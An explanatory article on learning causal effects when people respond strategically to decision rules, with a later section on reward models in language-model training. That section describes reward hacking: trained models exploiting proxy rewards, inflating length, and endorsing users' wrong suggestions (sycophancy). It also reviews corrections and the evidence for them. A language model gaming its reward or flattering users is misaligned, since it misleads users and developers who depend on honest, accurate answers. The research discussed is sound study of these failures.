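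Because applicants are assigned by coin flip, the two groups start out alike on average, even in things the company never recorded, such as love of programming. Nobody in the first group adds contributions, but half the applicants in the second add 40, which raises that group's mean X by 2. Dividing the difference in mean skill by the difference in mean X gives the causal effect of one unit of X on skill.

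| | World A | Mixed case | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean X | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference in mean skill | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Regression slope in the old records | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression slope among applicants paid by the 0.5 rule | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Only the ratio is right in every column. Refitting the regression after people respond brings the slope closer to the causal effect, but the new data still contain the old association between skill and contributions.

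We can see why the ratio works by writing skill as Y = cX + O, where c is the causal effect and O is everything else that affects skill. The difference in mean skill between the groups is c times the difference in mean X, plus the difference in mean O. The coin flip makes the difference in mean O zero on average, however strongly O and X are related among individuals.

The experiment can be small. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.05 in World A and smaller in World B. That is precise enough to answer a question we couldn't answer with a million old records.

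### Instrumental variables

Statisticians call the coin toss an instrument, and the method instrumental variable regression. An instrument must change X (relevance), affect Y only by changing X (exclusion), and be independent of the hidden causes of Y. Ordinary regression uses all the differences in X between people, while instrumental variable regression uses only the differences that the instrument produced.

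*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists another standard assumption, that hidden influences add to the outcome but don't change the size of the effect. If the effect differs between people, the ratio is an average that gives more weight to those who changed X more. Suppose we are in World B, but half the applicants who respond write code and the other half run a script. The ratio is then 0.25, which is the right figure for a company that keeps paying in the same way, but it would no longer apply if the company began to read the code.

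With several features, the usual method is two-stage least squares. The first stage uses the instruments to predict each person's features, and the second regresses the outcome on those predictions. Harris and colleagues recognized that an institution's own decision rules can serve as the instruments, since changing the rules' weights changes what people work on. They use one regression to estimate how the weights affect features and another to estimate how the weights affect outcomes, then calculate the causal effects from the two estimates.

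Take a university that scores applicants on the SAT and on school grades, with made-up numbers in convenient units. Raising the weight on the SAT by 1 leads applicants to raise their SAT scores by 4 and, because some of the same studying helps, their school grades by 1. Raising the weight on school grades by 1 raises SAT scores by 1 and school grades by 2. Later college grades go up by 0.5 in the first case and by 1 in the second. If s and h are the effects of SAT scores and school grades on college grades, then

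4s + h = 0.5 and s + 2h = 1.

The solution is s = 0 and h = 0.5. Rewarding SAT scores improved college grades only because studying for the SAT also improved school grades.

Finding the two unknown effects, s and h, requires two equations, so the university has to vary the two weights separately. If it always kept the weights in the same proportion, it could not solve for both effects.

### The admissions test

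Harris and colleagues tried the method on the partly simulated applicants described earlier, whose data they modelled on the records of 1,000 real students. They set the effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero and the effect of school grades to 0.5. Applicants came from advantaged or disadvantaged backgrounds. Before any extra effort, the disadvantaged applicants averaged 800 on the SAT and 1.8 in school grades, compared with 1,000 and 2.2 for the advantaged applicants. The disadvantaged applicants also needed more effort to improve, and the part of their college grades that didn't depend on either measure was one point lower.

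Each of 5,000 applicants faced a randomly drawn rule. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 more SAT points would raise college grades by about 0.05 points, and more data did not remove the error. The instrumental estimate converged on the true value of zero, and its error roughly halved each time the number of applicants quadrupled.

The simulated applicants behaved as the method assumes, so the test mainly confirms the mathematics. It also varied the admissions rule far more than a university would tolerate. Harris and colleagues suggest making slight changes to a reasonable rule, but they drew the SAT weight from such a wide distribution that more than a third of applicants would have faced a rule that marked them down for a higher score.

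The proofs assume that applicants know the rule, have quadratic costs and respond optimally, but the method itself works under weaker assumptions. In the coin-toss example, applicants can respond clumsily or for mistaken reasons, as long as the payment changes their contributions on average.

An institution that has changed its rule in the past may not need an experiment. In World A, retraining cut the company's slope from 0.5 to 0.167. Mean contributions fell by about 13 from one round of applicants to the next, while mean skill stayed the same, which suggests that contributions don't build skill. But this comparison assumes that the two rounds were otherwise alike. It would be wrong if the second round came during a hiring boom, when good programmers apply elsewhere.

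### Three goals for a decision rule

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three things an institution may want from its rule: accurate predictions after people respond, the best possible outcomes, or weights that equal the true causal effects. They use a hypothetical car insurer to show how these goals can conflict.

The insurer sees whether a driver owns a car, drives a minivan and has a motorcycle licence, but not how cautiously she drives. Only caution and the licence directly make accidents less likely, each by one unit. The licence helps because a motorcyclist understands what other motorcyclists will do. But drivers who learn to ride a motorcycle also become two units less cautious, because they come to enjoy thrills, while drivers who buy a new car become two units more cautious, to protect it. Minivans have no effect on accidents, but the people who drive them are often careful parents.

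If the insurer set its weights equal to the true effects, it would reward only the licence among the features it can see. That rule would cause accidents, because getting a licence changes a driver's safety by 1 − 2 = −1. To make people safer, the insurer should reward owning a car, even though that has no direct effect on accidents. By Shavit and colleagues' formula, the rule that improves safety most also penalises the licence, with half as large a weight. Owning a minivan helps predict accidents because it is a sign of caution, at least until people start buying minivans for the discount.

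The conflict arises because the data leave out caution. Shavit and colleagues write that if an institution can see every feature that affects the outcome, a rule that uses the true effects as weights meets all three goals. Their own formula doesn't support this claim for improvement. In the university example, no features are hidden and SAT scores have no effect on college grades, but rewarding SAT scores still makes applicants study. Among rules with the same sum of squared weights, the one that raises college grades most gives the SAT half as much weight as school grades. It raises college grades 12 percent more than a rule that rewards only school grades.

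Improvement is the easiest goal to pursue by experiment. The institution publishes a rule that rewards nothing, then one rule that rewards each feature, and compares average outcomes. It can also test all the rules at once on separate groups. It doesn't have to know which features are causal or what is missing from its data. Shavit and colleagues use such experiments to avoid the hardness theorem of Miller and colleagues, which concerned old records. In the coin-toss example, a company that only wants better programmers just needs to compare mean skill and can skip the division.

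Accuracy is harder to achieve. Shavit and colleagues propose a search in which the institution publishes a rule, measures the error, adjusts the weights and repeats. They show that the search works if the original model overestimates how much people's responses improve the outcome, as the company's model does in World A, because the weights then need to come down. If the model underestimates the improvement, the weights have to rise by an unknown amount, and the search is not guaranteed to work.

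This method for estimating the true effects applies only when every feature that matters is visible. The institution works out which rule would make people's features vary most informatively, publishes that rule, and fits an ordinary regression to the results.

### Learning by retraining

Banks may not want to ignore most of what they know about a borrower for the sake of an experiment, so *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2020) examines whether ordinary retraining could reveal the causal features without one. Suppose that success at university correlates with both good school grades and the make of car an applicant's parents drive to the visit day. If the university gives weight to the car, families will rent expensive ones, cars will predict success less well, and the university's next model will give them less weight.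 If it gives weight to grades, applicants will study and do better at university, which confirms that grades matter.

In a model by Bechavod and colleagues, people change whichever single feature raises their score most for what they spend. The institution periodically refits a least-squares regression on all the data collected so far. The researchers prove that the regression's weights approach the features' true effects, but only for features that enough people have changed. If two features have always been identical, a regression can't separate their effects until somebody changes one without the other.

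Retraining can therefore get stuck. In one of their examples, everybody starts with two features at zero and can raise either of them by one unit. The true effects are 1 and 2, but the first rule happens to favour the weaker feature, so everyone raises that one. Regression correctly estimates that feature's effect as 1, but the data contain no information about the other feature because nobody changed it. Standard software that picks the smallest weights that fit the data gives the other feature a weight of zero. The retrained rule then rewards only the weaker feature again, so people never raise the one that would help twice as much.

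Bechavod and colleagues solve this by giving untried features a large weight whenever the data don't determine their effects. People then change those features, and after at most one round per feature the institution has data on all of them. However, the institution has to offer a large reward for changes that may turn out to be useless, and a bank might like that no better than an open experiment.

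The more serious limitation is the assumption of no hidden causes, which means that everything the regression leaves out is unrelated to the features. World A violates this assumption, so retraining there settles at a slope of 0.295 although the true effect is zero, and more rounds would not correct it. The proof also covers only real changes to the features. If people fake a causal feature, the outcome doesn't change, and the regression understates what a real change would do.

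### Other routes from the rule to the outcome

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but it does not guarantee exclusion. Suppose the company in World A also trains its recruits, giving more training to those with higher predicted skill, so that each unit of prediction adds 0.2 to later skill. The mean prediction is 1 higher under the slope of 0.5 than under the slope of 0, so mean skill is 0.2 higher. Dividing this by 2, the difference in mean contributions, gives an estimated effect of 0.1 per contribution, even though contributions have no effect on skill.

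*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (2026) studies settings in which an institution uses people's features to decide who gets a treatment, and people change their features to qualify. It assumes that these changes don't themselves affect outcomes, so the rule affects outcomes only through who gets treated. Anyone who used such a rule as an instrument for the features would mistake the treatment's effect for an effect of the features.

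Incentives can also affect outcomes by changing hidden behaviour. If Shavit and colleagues' insurer randomised its discounts and used them as instruments, it would estimate an effect of 2 for owning a car and −1 for having a motorcycle licence, whereas the direct effects are 0 and 1. The estimates are correct for what happens when the insurer rewards each feature, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know each feature's direct effect. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when people can change hidden features as well as visible ones. If a hidden feature always changes together with a visible one, no amount of data can separate their effects. Harris and colleagues therefore assume that the hidden part, such as family background, is fixed, which is more plausible for university applicants than for drivers.

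The rule can also affect who applies. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) models candidates who decide whether to apply based on how a firm will screen them, and shows that a firm may be able to choose a rule that attracts applicants from only one group. If programmers with few contributions don't apply to the company because they hear about the slope of 0.5, the two groups it compares are no longer alike. The company can avoid this by tossing the coin after people have applied, provided they still have time to respond.

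*Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects in Strategic Equilibrium Systems* (2025) argues that valid instruments may not exist in strategic settings, because every variable may depend on what people expect. This is a good reason to distrust instruments found in old data. When a rule is randomised, its assignment doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, so the objection only casts doubt on exclusion, the assumption that the rule affects the outcome only through the variable being studied.

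### Seeing only the people who were hired

The coin-toss experiment measured everyone's skill, but employers usually learn how good people are only after hiring them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), which tests algorithms for screening résumés, calls this the "selective labels" problem. The firm in that study had interview results only for the applicants it had interviewed.

Selection can invalidate an otherwise valid instrument. Suppose the company in World A randomly assigns slopes of 0.25 and 0.5, hires the higher-scoring half of each group, and measures the hires' skill. Under the steeper slope, more of the hires get in by adding contributions.

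| Applicants hired | Slope 0.25 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean X | 2.40 | 4.10 |
| Mean skill | 0.44 | 0.21 |

The ratio is −0.14, so the company would conclude that contributing makes people worse programmers. In World B the same procedure gives the correct value, 0.5, because no hidden factor affects both contributions and skill. But the company can't assume it is in World B, since it is running the experiment to find out which world it is in.

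Vo, Aadil and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Strategic Learning with Competitive Selection*, showed how to correct for selection. The institution selects people by rank, using pairs of rules in which one rule's weights are all the same multiple of the other's, such as double. If everybody responds equally strongly, doubling the weights changes the scores but not their order. The same kinds of people get in under both rules, so the hidden differences cancel when the institution compares the averages. In simulated admissions, this method converged on the true effects, while ordinary regression and the method of Harris and colleagues both remained biased.

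The correction assumes that everyone responds in the same way. In World A, where g = 4 for all applicants, slopes of 0.25 and 0.5 select the same people, and the ratio is correctly zero. The ratio is wrong in the table above, which uses such a pair of rules but has half the applicants responding strongly and half not at all. The assumption is doubtful in practice, since people in the Kenyan experiment varied considerably in how easily they could change their behaviour. Hiring a few hundred applicants at random would solve the problem without this assumption, though few employers would want to do it.

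Competition between institutions adds another difficulty, because an applicant responds to every rule she cares about but can accept only one offer, so a change in one college's rule alters who enrols at another. Vo and colleagues show that all the colleges can recover the true effects if they rescale their weights in the same rounds. When two of three simulated colleges did so, the third gained a lot of accuracy by joining them, and the first two also gained. Vo and colleagues think that a regulator would have to organise this. Private employers who agreed on when to change their pay rules might have to justify the agreement to a competition authority.

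A selective institution may have little reason to take part. In the simulation with one college, admitted students had average college grades of 2.530 under the rule that was best for the college. Rules based on the causal effects and on ordinary regression both gave 2.511. The causal estimates were more accurate, but they didn't help the college get better students. Vo and colleagues want them mainly so that a regulator can check whether a college's rule discourages applicants from improving.

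### What an experiment costs

In either world, the coin assigns half the applicants a worse rule. In World A, predictions for applicants assigned the slope of 0.5 are less accurate than guessing the average, and many of these applicants work on contributions that teach them nothing. In World B, applicants assigned the slope of 0 get less accurate predictions and no reward for building their skill. Two equally good programmers with the same record may also get different salaries because the coin assigned them different slopes.

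Smaller differences between the rules would be easier to defend, but they require more applicants. If the company compared slopes of 0.45 and 0.55, mean X would differ by only 0.4, and the company would need 10,000 applicants instead of 400 for the same precision in World A.

The company also has to wait for the outcomes. Shavit and colleagues think their methods are better suited to settings where results come quickly, as with short-term loans, than to those where an institution wants to predict long-term professional success. They also assume that new people arrive in every round, since lingering effects of an earlier rule would make the rules harder to compare.

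None of these researchers tried their methods on real applicants. The Kenyan experiment did randomise rewards for real people, but it measured only how the rewards changed their phone use, not whether making more calls raised anyone's income.

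## Reward models in the training of language models

Outcomes for job applicants and borrowers take months or years to arrive, but researchers who train language models can observe the response to a rule as often as they like. Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the language model's answers change in response to it.

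### From comparisons to scores

A human rater reads a prompt (a user's question or request) and two answers, and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the rater prefers the first answer with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

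Any trait that is more common in preferred answers therefore earns reward. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60 percent of 700,000 comparisons. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would fit such data best by giving the longer one ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 extra points. Bold type, bullet points and agreement with the user can earn reward in the same way.

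Raters may prefer longer answers because they contain more, or because they like length itself. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, allow for the second possibility by drawing an arrow in their causal graph from the trait directly to the rater's choice. In the hiring example, the company eventually measured skill correctly, but a reward model predicts raters' choices, and if raters like length, length causes those choices. A developer who randomly lengthened answers and asked the raters again would find a causal effect on their choices, not on quality.

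Collecting more comparisons doesn't settle which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues prove this for the extreme case in which a trait and quality always rise and fall together. In that case, the data are equally consistent with raters caring or not caring about the trait.

### Training as a best response

The developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

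The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p/p₀) over the new model's answers, where p₀ is an answer's probability under the starting model and p its probability now. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, the best possible result makes p proportional to

p₀ × e^(r/β).

The objective has the same form as an applicant's best response, with reward replacing the benefit and the distance term replacing the manipulation cost.

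This formula turns a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to 0.41 extra points for a long answer, and the starting model gives a long answer half the time. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by e^4.1, or about 60, so the trained model gives one 98 percent of the time.

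A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how training can first help and then harm. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. The answers' true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which we can set to 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others.

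| | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As β starts to fall, probability moves mostly from the second answer to the first, which is an improvement. As β falls further, the third answer gets most of the probability because it has the highest reward, even though it is the worst answer.

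### Where the likeness fails

Unlike an applicant who wants a salary and decides how to get it, a language model can learn to exploit a reward model without wanting anything or knowing anything about the reward model, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well. Keeping the reward model secret from the language model therefore gives no protection, although secrecy did give the rules in the Kenyan experiment some.

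A developer also chooses β, which scales the penalty for changing the model's answers, whereas an employer has to guess how hard it is for applicants to add contributions. The penalty depends on how improbable an answer was under the starting model. A model that always gives an answer that used to appear once in a thousand times incurs a penalty of β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β, whether that answer is good or merely long.

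If the reward depended only on length, the formula would multiply the probabilities of all equally long answers to a prompt by the same factor, so good and bad answers of each length would keep their old proportions. If the starting model's longer answers were better on average, the trained model's answers would therefore improve, even in a case like World A, where length doesn't cause quality. Ideal training resembles a company selecting among existing applicants rather than applicants running scripts.

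The reward model must still correctly capture how length relates to quality in the starting model's own answers. Often it doesn't, because raters have biases and the comparisons may come from other models. Training also moves the model towards answers that were rare in the comparisons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the error "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes which answers the reward model scores. Real training also doesn't solve the formula exactly, but proceeds by many small adjustments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that these adjustments favour surface traits because such traits are easier to produce than better reasoning.

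### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this goes. In place of human raters they used a "gold" reward model, and they optimised language models against weaker proxies for it. The proxy's score kept rising as training went on, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, a formula of the form

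d(a − b ln d)

fits the gold score under reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), and at 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

Later work found over-optimisation in other training methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not cure it and might make it worse. Other developers score answers against a written list of criteria. In one medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

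*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) relates the limit on useful optimisation to the amount of data. With M comparisons and a permitted KL distance of K, performance grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. Once ln M is the smaller, further optimisation doesn't help, and doubling the attainable gain would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

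### Making the reward ignore a trait

If collecting more data is too expensive, a developer might instead try to stop the reward from depending on irrelevant traits. Wang, Zhao and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance, which means an answer's reward would be the same if the irrelevant trait alone were different. Testing this directly requires two versions of each answer that differ only in that trait, but it is hard to halve an answer's length, for example, without changing what it tells the user.

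Their method therefore enforces the weaker condition that rewards be statistically independent of the trait. It groups answers, for example by length, and penalizes the reward model during training when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. A "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

Invariance implies independence only in the causal graph that the researchers assume, and World A violates that assumption. In World A, skill is a perfectly invariant score because changing someone's contributions does not change their skill. But skill has a correlation of 0.71 with contributions, so the penalty would count against it. The best linear score that is independent of contributions is Y − X/2, where Y is skill and X is contributions, and its correlation with skill is only 0.71 instead of 1.

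Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a planted bias. In 80 percent of 1,727 comparisons, the preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right", and in the rest the rejected answer did. They trained language models against each reward model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. For 93 percent of prompts, all 50 answers contained the phrase when the reward model was an ordinary one. The penalty reduced this to 63 percent, and its conditional version reduced it to 20 percent.

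This does test optimisation, but only narrowly, because the user in these prompts had suggested the correct answer and so the phrase was true. The test shows that the method can suppress a phrase, but not that it makes a model less willing to endorse mistakes. The conditional version also did badly on film reviews, where the trained model classified about 59 percent correctly, compared with 74 percent for the ordinary method and 88 percent for the unconditional penalty.

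### Training on altered comparisons

Liu and colleagues change the comparisons instead of the training objective. They take answers written for one prompt and pair them with another prompt. An answer that fits the prompt beats one that doesn't, and two answers that don't fit tie. Long answers with neat bullet points now often lose or tie, so length and formatting predict the winner less well. After removing the pairs that an ordinary reward model already handled well, they had 2.4 million comparisons.

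The method treats every trait that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, so no one has to list the irrelevant traits. But agreement with the user does depend on the prompt. An answer that endorses the user's mistake fits the conversation, so the added comparisons don't train the reward model to score it lower.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a method called CROME in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They ask a language model to name the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and then to rewrite the answer to make one of them better or worse. Each rewrite forms a new comparison with the original. They also match pairs of answers with unrelated questions and label each pair a tie. Rewriting may change other attributes too, for example by making a more accurate answer longer, and the ties are partly meant to cancel such side effects.

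### Splitting the representation

Two methods from 2026 use a model's internal numerical representation of an answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's representation into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. A separate component predicts raters' choices from the non-causal part, and training alters the representation to make those predictions fail. Another component must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which keeps information from being lost.

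The procedure cannot guarantee that the part it labels causal is actually causal, because training pushes whatever predicts raters' choices into that part. If raters favour long answers, length predicts their choices and belongs there by this criterion. A planted phrase reduced the method's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model, but this may be due to a limit on how much information the causal part can hold.

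*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from a separate language model's representation of the answer. A small reconstruction error suggests that the answer addresses the prompt, and the error is used to adjust the reward model's training. The decoder ranked the original answer above a padded or flattering rewrite in 88 percent of 300 test pairs. But a good refusal of a harmful request can look off-topic, and accuracy on safety questions fell.

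### Held-out accuracy and optimisation

The table compares each method with an ordinary reward model. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Best-of-N means generating N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Win rates are against GPT-4's answers, as judged by a language model and adjusted for length.

| | Held-out accuracy, ordinary → new | Optimisation | Result, ordinary → new |
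|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 80.6% → 84.2% | Best-of-64 | Win rate 40.5% → 62.8% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 81.2% → 87.8% | Best-of-32 | New method wins 45% of direct comparisons, loses 22% |
| Lu and colleagues | 83.2% → 86.8% | Best-of-8 | Win rate 48.3% → 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 67.9% → 70.1% | PPO | Correct final answers 67.8% → 74.0% |

Best-of-N is a mild test because it can make an answer at most N times as probable as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. Liu and colleagues also trained language models on answers ranked by their reward model, and the win rate rose from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. An older method that corrects only for length reached 48.3 percent in the same test, so most of that gain may come from correcting for length.

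Yang and colleagues' results show why tests of reward models have to include optimisation. One of their baselines, InfoRM, had a held-out accuracy of 66.1 percent, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9 percent. But the language model trained against InfoRM with PPO got 48.0 percent of final answers right, down from 66.9 percent before training.

Several groups have tested the method of Liu and colleagues, but mostly as a baseline for a method of their own, so independent comparisons are scarce. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found it effective. Srivastava and colleagues measured a gain of 1.3 percentage points over an ordinary reward model and Lu and colleagues one of 2.7, compared with 3.5 in the original study. Both groups found that accuracy on safety questions fell, by 3 and 9 points, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement. Lu and colleagues had to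 adapt the method to a type of reward model that doesn't allow ties, which may explain part of the difference.

### Who decides that a trait is irrelevant

Wang, Zhao and colleagues have to name the trait they want the reward to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to identify the relevant attributes, but their method still depends on a judgement about which attributes matter. That judgement is often hard because the same trait can be padding in one answer and substance in another.

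*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing corrections for reward models' bias towards long answers often made the models worse at recognising good answers that were longer than the alternatives. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing correct answers of about 170 words with padded versions of about 480. The oldest model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that bias, scored them lower, sometimes so much lower that a concise wrong answer beat a wordy correct one.

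Agreement with the user is even harder to separate from quality. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. They tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponded to agreement, a method that had worked for length and for a bias against expressing uncertainty. But they couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or doing other damage.

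Naming a trait helps developers correct for it when the trait is visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from a list of named traits, so a developer can read the weight on each. The fitted weight was positive for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the written principles behind the comparisons discouraged it. Penalising sycophancy reduced but did not eliminate the trained models' sensitivity to users' stated opinions.

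### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Removing one trait from the reward can also make another trait worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on length in some runs. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the share of factual questions the model answered correctly in its own words fell from 56 to 41 percent, and its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models give them low scores anyway.

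The model's scores on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so anyone who checked only those scores or the length of the answers would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, and vary only the starting language model. The correction succeeds cleanly in one case and has a side effect in another. In the other two it makes answers worse, either by shifting the pressure to another trait or by overcorrecting. Any score computed on the test data is identical in all four cases, even one that uses the answers' true quality. The company had the same difficulty telling World A from World B.

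The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. Twelve had a measured improvement after optimisation but no check of a stated list of other traits. They recommend testing a correction on the answers the trained model produces, with at least two starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together.

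*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and deceptive answers, covering 13 ways of earning undeserved reward, and found severe failures on some of them. A developer can now correct for these 13, but with continued training a language model can still learn others that the test doesn't cover.
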